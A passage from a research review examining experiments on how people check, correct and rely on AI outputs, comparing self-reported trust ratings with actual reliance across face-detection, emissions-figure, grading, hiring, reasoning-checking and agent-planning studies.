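The ratings therefore did not reflect a change in how people treated the outputs they found hard to judge for themselves, which were the ones where they most needed the model to be right. The change was too small to matter much here. But when a radiologist reads films, a second opinion is worth having on the hard cases, and a single rating at the end would also miss a larger change confined to those cases.

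### Errors before an update

The second experiment, with 354 participants, tested whether a bad or good first session affects how people treat the next version of a model. In the first session of 40 photographs, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. People then waited five seconds while the program supposedly updated the model with feedback from all users. The second session was the same for everyone, with the model right 60% of the time, so any difference between the groups had to come from the first session.

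The quality of the first session made almost no difference to the second. Average agreement in the second session was 0.63 for people whose first session had been poor, 0.62 for the middle group and 0.61 for people whose first session had been good. Their ratings were 3.38, 3.43 and 3.34 respectively (p = 0.821), and feedback accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups. Honeycutt and colleagues likewise found that rising or falling accuracy made no detectable difference to trust.

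The only measure that differed with the first session was feedback accuracy on wrong boxes, which was 0.68 after a poor first session and 0.70 after a good one. People who thought the model had improved may have relied on it slightly more. The difference is statistically significant, but the test did not account for differences between people in how they handle right and wrong boxes, an omission that can make a tiny gap look reliable.

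Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. If so, the same reviewers could work on successive versions. But every group received the message about the update, so the experiment can't show that the message caused the reset. People may simply have judged each box by looking at the face.

People also filled in the questionnaire after the first session, when one group had seen a model twice as accurate as another group's. Those answers would bear directly on whether ratings track a model's quality, but the paper reports only one set of averages, apparently from the end of the second session.

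### How far the face experiments apply

In these experiments, the box was both the model's output and its explanation. Pesenti and colleagues describe it as the explanation for a classifier's decision that a photograph contains a face. But every photograph contained a face, and their instructions told participants that the model was trained to find the face by placing a box around it. A person who moved the box was therefore correcting the model's answer. No participant had to deal with a right answer given for a wrong reason, as in the example of the film with the metal token. Explanatory interactive learning was designed for that case.

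The simulation also matters because the researchers placed the wrong boxes by hand, so the errors had no common cause for people to discover. A real classifier that relies on a token fails in a pattern, and someone who works out the pattern early could use it for the rest of the session. That might produce a much stronger order effect that is also useful. The instructions for the first experiment also asked people to evaluate the model's accuracy without mentioning that it would learn from them.

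The six-second limit gave people enough time to find a face but not to study an explanation. The researchers excluded the roughly 6–8% of responses that were missing or came at the last moment. People were probably least sure about these photographs, so the model's suggestion might have swayed them most there.

Effort may explain why the order of errors mattered more for the cooking videos. Checking a search result meant watching videos, so a student with a good impression of the model could save a lot of work by believing it. Moving a box took one click, the same as confirming it, and the evidence was already on the screen. No experiment has varied both the effort of checking and the order of errors, so this is a guess.

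### A single severe error at the end

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found a recency effect instead. Their 364 participants imagined they were military operators or social media moderators and reviewed 14 images that a simulated system had classified. They said whether they agreed with each classification and then saw the correct answer. Most groups saw one false alarm, in which the system labelled something harmless as dangerous. It came on the first image, the last image or somewhere in between, and it was either severe or minor, as rated by an earlier group of 117 people. The remaining groups saw no errors.

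| Average trust (1 to 5) | Severe error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| On the first image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Somewhere in between | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| On the last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error (control groups) | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A minor error made no difference to trust, regardless of when it occurred. Trust was lowest when a severe error came on the last image, and all the significant differences were in the military scenario. Some people who saw the error first said they had changed their minds as they saw more correct answers. One moderator wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

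The case for recency is weaker than these averages suggest. Freel and colleagues do not list the most important comparison, between severe errors on the first and last images, among their significant pairwise differences. The two control groups saw no errors, yet their averages differ by 0.14, which gives some idea of how much these averages vary by chance. When the researchers removed the control groups, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

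The study also measured only self-reported trust. One of the 12 statements on its trust scale is that the system is risky to interact with, so a severe false alarm could lower the score without changing anyone's view of how often the system is right. When the error came on the last image, people went straight to the questionnaire and saw no more images, so there was no way to observe whether they would rely on the system less.

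Freel and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every image, which rarely happens when people correct a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which such feedback made a large difference. Without feedback on their answers, people found an adviser that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. The order of errors can hardly affect people who don't know which outputs were errors. This can't fully explain the level ratings in the face experiments, because people could see most of the mistakes on the easy photographs for themselves. But it may apply to work where errors are harder to spot, such as checking figures in company reports, where Beck and colleagues also found no effect of first impressions.

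## Experiments on whether reviewers catch and fix errors

In the face experiments, correcting a box took no more work than confirming it. But in most checking jobs, a reviewer who marks an output as wrong has the extra work of finding the right answer. Some experiments have varied how much work a correction took, the supposed source of the output, or the reasons shown with it, and recorded which errors people let through.

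### Flagging an error when it means more work

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures from ten tables in company reports. Each screen gave one figure "according to the AI", such as a company's direct greenhouse-gas emissions in 2020, and people marked it as correct or incorrect. The AI was simulated, and the researchers modelled its wrong figures on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

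The researchers varied three things independently, which gave eight groups. Half of the people had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the people learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the base pay of £1.95. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

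Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference, but people who had to type corrections marked fewer figures as incorrect, which raised undercorrection and lowered overcorrection. Beck and colleagues interpret this as people saving themselves work, as survey respondents do when they learn to give answers that lead to fewer follow-up questions.

Yet the people who had to type were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). With four wrong figures and three right ones, the two error rates affect accuracy as follows:

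$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{3 \times \text{fall in overcorrection} - 4 \times \text{rise in undercorrection}}{7}$$

If undercorrection had stayed the same, overcorrection would have had to fall by about five points for accuracy to rise by two. Undercorrection rose, so overcorrection must have fallen further. The typing requirement therefore mostly discouraged mistaken flags, though it also discouraged some correct ones. If a missed error does more harm than a needless flag, as it often does, the group that had to type did a worse job despite its higher accuracy.

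The difference in accuracy was no longer significant in a regression that adjusted for people's age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time on the task. Beck and colleagues explain that people made fewer corrections but also overcorrected less, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The remaining difference of two percentage points amounts to one more table judged correctly for every seven people, and a difference that small can easily lose significance when the analysis changes. Adjusting for time may also have removed part of the difference, because typing takes time and people who spent longer were more accurate in the regression. The unadjusted comparison is fair because the researchers assigned the typing requirement at random, but neither analysis supports more than a very small gain.

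The regression also weakens the claim about missed errors. Beck and colleagues report that it showed significant falls in corrections and overcorrection, but no significant rise in undercorrection. There is good evidence that extra work makes people flag less, but the evidence that it makes them miss more errors comes only from the simpler comparison.

They suggest having some people judge the outputs and others repair the flagged ones, so that nobody can save work by marking a wrong figure as correct.

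### Errors people caught and errors they missed

The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. People caught 82% of figures with a mistake in the digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions, even though the rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company, appeared at the bottom of every screen. If we weight the four kinds of error equally, people missed about a third of the wrong figures.

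Most people also rejected a correct figure from BlackBerry's report. Only 21% accepted it, because seeing that it was right required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Overcorrection was scored on three correct figures, so this one alone added about 26 percentage points to the average rate. It may also help explain the odd result for typing. Someone who doubts BlackBerry's figure but can't find a better one to type has a reason to accept it, which counts as a right answer. Beck and colleagues do not break down the effect of typing by table, so this is only a possibility.

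These results suggest that people missed the hard errors more because they lacked knowledge than because they didn't try. Money did not help, and people spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Like someone who doesn't know the definitions, a radiologist who doesn't know that hospitals use different metal tokens could study the heat map carefully and still find nothing to correct.

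### People who like AI and people who doubt it

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked some of the participants six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. The half who were more sceptical of AI flagged more figures, missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time, and they call attitude the strongest predictor of performance.

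This is some of the better evidence that a questionnaire can predict who will miss errors. But the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else, such as a habit of reading closely, could lead people both to doubt AI and to catch its mistakes. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered the survey. The others joined later because too few of those invited came back, and they performed about as well as the people who liked AI most. The questions were also about AI in general, not about trust in the system that had supposedly extracted the figures.

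The sceptics' higher accuracy also depends partly on how often the system was wrong. Suppose one reviewer flags 10 percentage points more of both the correct and the wrong figures than another does. Her accuracy is 1.4 points higher if four in seven figures are wrong, but 8 points lower if the system is right 90% of the time. A company that chose sceptical reviewers for a good model might miss fewer errors but make more mistakes overall.

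### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, every figure supposedly came from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have checked a colleague's work more carefully. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years of experience. Each teacher read one student's answers in a subject that matched their own, along with a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system.

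The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong, and a checklist made this easy to see by marking each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

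| Average distance from the fair grade | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. In a regression that adjusts for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label made the remaining error 0.30 points, or 22%, larger (p = 0.003). The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both differences are small next to the error that teachers left under either label, which was about half of the original 3 points.

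When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval, −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues also write that doubts about the AI led teachers to "fully close the gap" when it was lenient. The gap that closed was between the two labels. Under both labels, teachers were further from the fair grade in the lenient case than in the harsh one.

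Differences in effort can't explain any of this, because every teacher had to enter a grade and an 8 takes no longer to type than a 5. The task wasn't hard either. The teachers only had to count the correct answers, although some may have thought that a grade should reflect more than the count.

Teachers' stated views of AI would not have predicted this. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03, and their belief that it could grade fairly averaged 0.03. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this contradiction was the most surprising finding and that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". This may not conflict with the emissions study, where sceptics caught more errors, because Beck and colleagues compared sceptical people with less sceptical ones, while the Greek study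 compared two labels among teachers who were lukewarm about AI on average. The most sceptical of those teachers may well have corrected the AI's grade the most.

The researchers' explanation is that a harsh grade makes an AI look competent. After entering their own grade, teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the first grade on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. The researchers estimate that ratings of ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and ratings of responsibility for about 47%. These total more than 100%, so they can't be separate causes.

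A more serious difficulty is that the paper states that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient grades, but explains the result for harsh grades by saying that the AI label raised perceived ability. If the first statement is right, the reported 73% would mean that teachers who thought less of the grader's ability ended up further from the fair grade, which is the opposite of deferring to a grader who seems competent. The effect of the label is fairly secure because it rests on random assignment, but the reason for it is still unknown.

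The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Since the estimates for different groups overlap, this is weak evidence that these teachers defer to AI more than others. The age difference fits with the emissions study, in which people under 35 missed more errors than older people.

### Whether an explanation helps people spot an error

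Neither experiment showed people reasons for the output. An explanation might help a reviewer because a wrong answer often comes with an obviously bad reason. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested this under conditions that should have made the reviewer's task easy.

Their 218 participants, 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants, as judged by graduate students of organisational psychology, and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a local explanation, a bar chart showing how five details, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

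When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one case, the chart showed the applicant's English and final grade as counting against him, though his CV showed fluent English and an above-average grade. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV, notice the mismatch and move further from the score.

People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = 0.003). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation. With accurate scores, the charts made no detectable difference. Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that the explanations convinced people more than they revealed errors. This part of the analysis was exploratory, although the researchers had written beforehand that explanations might have such an effect. (The paper gives p < 0.001 for the test of whether the charts affected wrong scores differently from accurate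 ones, but the test statistic implies about 0.007.)

With or without the charts, people moved much further from wrong scores than from accurate ones, an average of 26.9 points compared with 14.7. The charts narrowed this difference, although they should have widened it.

Participants also rated their trust in the algorithm after every applicant, far more often than in most studies. People who trusted the algorithm more stayed closer to its scores, with a correlation of about 0.57 for the wrong ones. Yet the explanations changed how closely people followed those scores without detectably changing their trust. The explanations also raised how well people felt they understood the algorithm, from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Someone who tested the charts only with questionnaires would have concluded that they improved understanding and did no harm.

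This is a problem for explanatory interactive learning, which depends on people noticing bad reasons. These reasons were visibly bad, and the evidence against them was on the same page. But nobody asked the participants to correct the charts, and people who have to mark each bar as right or wrong might read them more critically.

Shortcuts are harder to notice than a misread CV, because the explanation doesn't contradict anything on the page. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested several common kinds of explanation on models they had trained to rely on misleading cues. The explanations did little to help users discover a cue they didn't already know about, especially one that doesn't stand out as an object, such as a blurred background. A radiologist who suspects the token can check whether the heat map is bright over the corner, but the map is much less help to one who suspects nothing.

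### Checking a language model's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which gives people much more to check than a heat map or a bar chart. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users said they reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often, though the researchers had picked them for their familiarity with these models.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a program meant to make a model's reasoning easier to check. The program divides the reasoning into steps that a reader can verify one at a time, each with its goal, assumptions and result. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on. If a reader finds a mistake, she comments on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

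In the experiment, 80 online workers checked Llama 3.3's answers to four school-level word problems, two of which the model had got wrong. Llama 3.3 is old by current standards. One group saw the structured steps and the other saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| | Structured steps (37 people) | Ordinary text (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
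| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one of the two errors | 13 | 24 |
| Errors they caught that their feedback fixed | 36% | 60% |

People rated the structured steps as easier to use and more useful, but they did not catch or fix more errors with them. The structured group did worse on every behavioural measure, though none of the differences that Schröppel tested was significant. The evidence for higher perceived usefulness is also weak. Schröppel used one-sided tests for the ratings and two-sided tests for behaviour, and the difference in usefulness would probably not have been significant in a two-sided test.

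Across both groups, 43 of the 80 participants caught neither of the two wrong answers. Participants judged about 65% of the answers correctly, while accepting every answer would have scored 50%. Yet they rated their trust in the system at about 6 out of 7. The problems were sums that most adults can do, and a quarter of the participants could earn a bonus for doing well.

Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured reasoning may have cancelled out its benefits. It was about 1,090 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 345 for the ordinary text. Reading it takes effort whether or not the answer is wrong, which could make people skim.

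*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports better results. People who explored the reasoning as an interactive graph found the exact step with the error 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for people who read plain text. Interactive formats also made people faster and better at judging whether the reasoning was right. So the way a program displays its reasoning can help people find errors. The speed fits Schröppel's suspicion about length, because people who spend less time reading have more time to check. But the two programs differed in many other ways, and no experiment has separated the effect of length from that of layout.

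Both experiments used errors that a careful reader could find in the text. These errors are easier to catch than the problem with the token, where the answer is right and the written reasons may look right too.

### Editing an agent's plan

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling other software, for example to book a flight. If it writes a plan first, people can correct the plan before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online workers supervised such an agent, built on GPT-3.5, through six simulated tasks. The plans were flawed for three tasks, all involving money or repairs, and good for the other three, which involved an alarm, a flight and a trip to Japan.

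The researchers split people into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Another could supervise the agent as it worked, by approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it. A third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the task's result was correct.

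| Task | Plan score: unedited | Plan score: edited | Success: no control | Success: supervising only | Success: editing only | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
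| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing improved one plan and made most of the others worse. In the terms used for single outputs, people undercorrected the bad plans and overcorrected the good ones. The plan for the currency task put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so nobody who had to accept the plan could succeed. People who could edit it only needed to split the step, and the tutorial had explained this rule, but just 10–13% of them got the right result. Editing also lowered the scores of all three good plans, and it significantly lowered the success rate on the alarm task.

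Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they deleted 394 steps. But they couldn't see which action a step would produce until the agent carried it out, when it was too late to change the plan. Participants also asked for an undo button, which EluciDebug had offered a decade earlier. The harm may have come partly from editing without seeing the consequences, as with the sentiment models that people made worse one word at a time.

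Supervising the agent helped more in the one task with an obvious mistake to stop. The plan for the Japan trip was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, though more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

Having both kinds of control made the work more demanding, and people who had control over a stage were less confident about its result. Success averaged 56% with both kinds and 54% with neither, which is not a significant difference.

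Before the agent started, people said yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as calibrated if it was yes to a perfect plan or no to a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50%. Three of the six plans were flawed, so someone who said yes to everything would also have scored 50%. Most people did say yes to nearly everything, and one participant wrote of the default plans that "they looked fine". In the two groups that couldn't edit, the reported averages imply that people trusted good and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their answers gave almost no indication of which plans needed correcting.

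The measure is somewhat unfair to participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The flawed plan for the credit card payment succeeded 78% of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable. Trusting the perfect plan for the Japan trip counted as calibrated, although the agent then failed 94% of the time. But people did little better once they could see the outcome. Among those with no control, only 37% were right about whether the trip had been planned correctly.

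After all six tasks, the participants filled in a longer questionnaire about trust in automation. Their answers did not differ significantly between the four groups, even though some people had repaired the agent's work and others had only watched.

These results probably make plan editing look slightly better than it is, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. The agent is also out of date, and current ones make far fewer of these mistakes. But a better agent may not make editing safer, because people would have fewer bad plans to fix and more good ones to make worse. In four of the six tasks, people already lowered the quality or the success of something the agent had mostly got right.

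## Experiments that compare stated trust with reliance

Researchers have compared trust ratings with behaviour most directly in experiments on advice, where a person decides whether to follow a system's recommendation but cannot change the system. Two earlier papers motivated this comparison. *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI's help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

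The claim that trust predicts reliance can mean three things, and the evidence for each differs. Suppose a hospital asks its radiologists to rate how much they trust a classifier. Radiologists who give higher ratings may accept more of its predictions. Ratings and acceptance may also change together, so that if adding heat maps raises the ratings, it raises acceptance too. Or the ratings may predict appropriate reliance, meaning that radiologists who give high ratings accept the right predictions and reject the wrong ones. The first is a correlation across people, and it doesn't establish either of the others. A hospital that uses ratings to choose between two displays needs the second to be true, and one that uses them to predict who will catch the classifier's mistakes needs the third.

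### People who give higher ratings follow the system more

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict (true or false), the model's certainty, and two source documents they could open. The verdict was right for half the claims. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the model's certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. At the end, they rated ten statements about the system, which gave each person a trust score from 10 to 50.

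Trust scores had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people used the verdict. Squaring that correlation shows that a straight-line relationship with trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in reliance, leaving about 82% unexplained. If we picked two participants at random, the one with the higher trust score would also be the one who used the verdict more often about 64% of the time (assuming that both measures are roughly normally distributed), compared with 50% by chance.

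Some of the unexplained variation is noise. Each person made only eight decisions, so two people with the same tendency to follow the system could easily differ by a decision or two, and a longer task would probably give a higher correlation. But other features of the study probably raised the correlation. Four of the ten statements are about relying on the system, including "I would not hesitate to use the information". People also gave their ratings after making their decisions, and someone who has just used six of the eight verdicts has a reason to say she feels comfortable using them.

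*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so the correlation of 0.425 in both works is a single result. If the ratings are "subjective reliance", as the thesis calls them, the correlation measures how well people can report their own behaviour, and 0.425 looks rather low.

The overall correlation of 0.425 also conflicts with the negative correlations that both works report between the ratings and following the system within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining the groups could not produce a positive 0.425, because they hardly differed in average trust or average reliance. Accidentally reversed coding of one variable would explain the signs but not the sizes, since correlations of these sizes in groups this similar could give an overall figure of no more than about 0.36. A positive link is still more likely, given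 the findings of other studies, but its size is uncertain.

After each claim, participants reported what they had based their decision on. Those with higher trust scores reported using the explanation more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the source documents less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations account for 7% and 8% of the variation, which means many people with high trust scores also read the documents.

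The result can also depend on which kind of trust the questionnaire measures. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people decided on a flood-protection budget before and after an AI assistant argued that it was too high. They also rated their competent trust (broadly, the belief that the assistant is good at its job) and their emotional trust (feeling comfortable depending on it). People with higher competent trust were more likely to follow the assistant (standardised coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040), but emotional trust did not significantly predict whether they did.

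The researchers also measured how much the assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts who had recommended the budget. Higher competent trust was associated with a larger reduction (0.196) and higher emotional trust with a smaller one (−0.200), although the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated (about 0.77). Because these coefficients were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, an average of the two ratings would have shown almost no relationship with persuasion.

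People who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant's competence lower, yet followed it more. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge the advice, or followed it strategically without thinking highly of its source. A company that compared AI enthusiasts with novices by their competence ratings would have misjudged which group relied on the assistant more. As in the fact-checking study, people gave their ratings after making their decisions, so changing their minds may have led them to see the assistant as more competent, rather than seeing it as competent leading them to change their minds.

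### Confidence in oneself

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured people's confidence in their own ability, which ratings of a system leave out, as well as their expectations of an AI. Its 240 participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items in each task. They answered each item themselves or let the AI answer it, then saw the correct answer. The AI was simulated and was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures. Before the first item and after each one, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next item right, and rated their confidence in their own ability on the same scale.

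The odds that people would let the AI answer were about twice as high when their estimate of it was 40 points higher, and a little over half as high when their self-confidence was 40 points higher, with the other measure held constant in each case. The coefficients are 1.92 for beliefs about the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence, each with a standard error of more than 0.3, so the difference between their sizes could easily be chance, although Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the dominant influence. A questionnaire that covers only the AI leaves out self-confidence, which may matter almost as much.

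These estimates measure perceived accuracy rather than stated trust. Their timing is better than in the two previous studies, because people gave each estimate before the decision it was supposed to predict. But the analysis mixes comparisons between people with comparisons of the same person at different times, so it can't show how much a person's reliance rises when their own estimate does.

### Explanations that leave trust unchanged

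Researchers who use trust ratings to compare explanations assume that a change in the ratings comes with a change in behaviour. In the fact-checking experiment, neither changed much. Average trust was 33.9 out of 50 with explanations of the verdict, 33.4 with explanations of the certainty and 32.0 with neither. People used 58%, 52% and 54% of the verdicts respectively, and none of these differences was significant.

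People checked the documents less when they had explanations. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55–57% with explanations. Neither the trust scores nor the reliance rates showed this drop. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations often gave people enough information to decide. People who had explanations did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. But these documents were short, and the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant parts. If an explanation left out the passage that contradicted the verdict, a person who no longer opened the documents would miss it.

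*Personalized to Persuade* varied whether the assistant was warm, with praise and emojis, or neutral, and whether it connected its arguments to the person's job, studies or hobbies. Neither warmth nor personalization had a detectable effect on trust or decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Each change alone made the assistant less persuasive, by about seven points on the 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, but trust ratings did not reflect this difference.

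Two experiments in which stated trust and reliance both stayed level can't establish that they move together. Experiments in which one of them changed are more informative, and several of these count against using trust ratings as a substitute for measuring behaviour. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, bar charts kept people closer to wrong scores without detectably changing their trust. In Ghai and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the early model less but agreed with it more. In Pesenti and colleagues' experiment, people gave the same trust ratings whether errors came early or late, although they treated the hard photographs differently.

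Meta-analyses have mostly examined trust and reliance separately. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that people made no better decisions with explained advice than with advice alone. Both results could hold if explanations tend to raise trust without improving decisions. But they come from different sets of studies, so they can't show whether the people whose trust rose also relied on the system more.

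### Ratings and reliance after a good or bad record

A system's track record has a clearer effect on both measures, at least when people learn which answers were right. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers.

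At the end, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The table compares this rating with how often they adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Rating, answers shown | Followed, answers shown | Rating, answers not shown | Followed, answers not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
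| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

When students saw the answers, ratings and reliance fell together. The three groups ranked in the same order on both measures, so a researcher could have inferred from the ratings which assistant people relied on most, but the ratings would have been a poor guide to how much they relied on it. Students who watched the assistant get all four questions wrong gave it an average rating of 2.5, well below the middle of the scale, but still adopted its answer 61% of the time afterward.

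This is more reasonable than it sounds. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21% on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess. The researchers estimated that students would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance. The observed rate was about 21 percentage points higher, but with only 37 students in the group, that difference could easily be ten points larger or smaller. Students also gave their ratings after learning whether the fifth answer was right, so some of those who had followed the assistant had just found out that it had misled them again. They may have meant that they wouldn't make the same mistake next time.

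A later experiment with 420 students supports the idea that their own uncertainty made the difference. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had talked to an assistant and seen the correct answers, 21% gave in if it had always been wrong before, which was not significantly above chance, and 67% gave in if it had always been right. How much students relied on an assistant with an equally bad record therefore depended heavily on whether they were confident in an answer of their own.

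Even without the correct answers, students thought that the assistant with a perfect record had said incorrect things less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), a significant difference. Yet all three groups followed the assistant about equally often. The researchers suggest that students may have had a vague sense of the errors that was too weak to affect their decisions, or may have judged the assistant by how often they had ended up agreeing with it. Differences also had little room to appear because all three groups followed the assistant about 90% of the time.

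The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Reliance on an AI adviser was 90% when it had a perfect record and 55% when its record was mixed, and people also rated the adviser with the perfect record as more reliable. For human advisers, a perfect record made no significant difference to reliance (51% against 45%) or to ratings of reliability. The ratings matched the behaviour for both kinds of adviser, which is some of the best evidence that trust and reliance can move together, but the cause was a visible record of right and wrong answers rather than an explanation.

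All of these comparisons are between group averages. They show that students gave lower ratings to an assistant with a worse record and relied on it less, but not that the students who gave the lowest ratings were the ones who ignored it. In the group that gave the always-wrong assistant an average rating of 2.5, the students who followed it could have been those who rated it 4 or those who rated it 1.

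### Whether trusting people accept the right advice

A person who follows a system more often will accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, unless she can tell them apart. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they distinguished them fairly well. Warren and colleagues did not test whether people with higher trust scores were better or worse at this. Half the verdicts were wrong, so if trust raised acceptance of both kinds equally, people with more trust would have made no better decisions than people with less. The correlation of 0.425 is compatible with trust improving decisions, worsening them or making no difference.

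Explanations made almost no difference to people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. People accepted right verdicts more often than wrong ones by 39 percentage points with explanations of the certainty, and by 37 points with explanations of the verdict or with neither. The researchers note that this is better than in some earlier studies, where fluent explanations persuaded people of false conclusions. They think having the evidence on the same screen protected people.

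*Personalized to Persuade* can't address appropriate reliance at all, because neither side of the budget dispute was right.

In the first experiment on track records, an assistant that had been right all four times then argued for a wrong answer with 24 students and persuaded 96% of them. By most standards, these students' trust was well calibrated, because it matched everything they had seen, but it did not help them spot the wrong answer. Across all three groups, 51% of students had the last question right before the conversation and 47% had it right afterwards.

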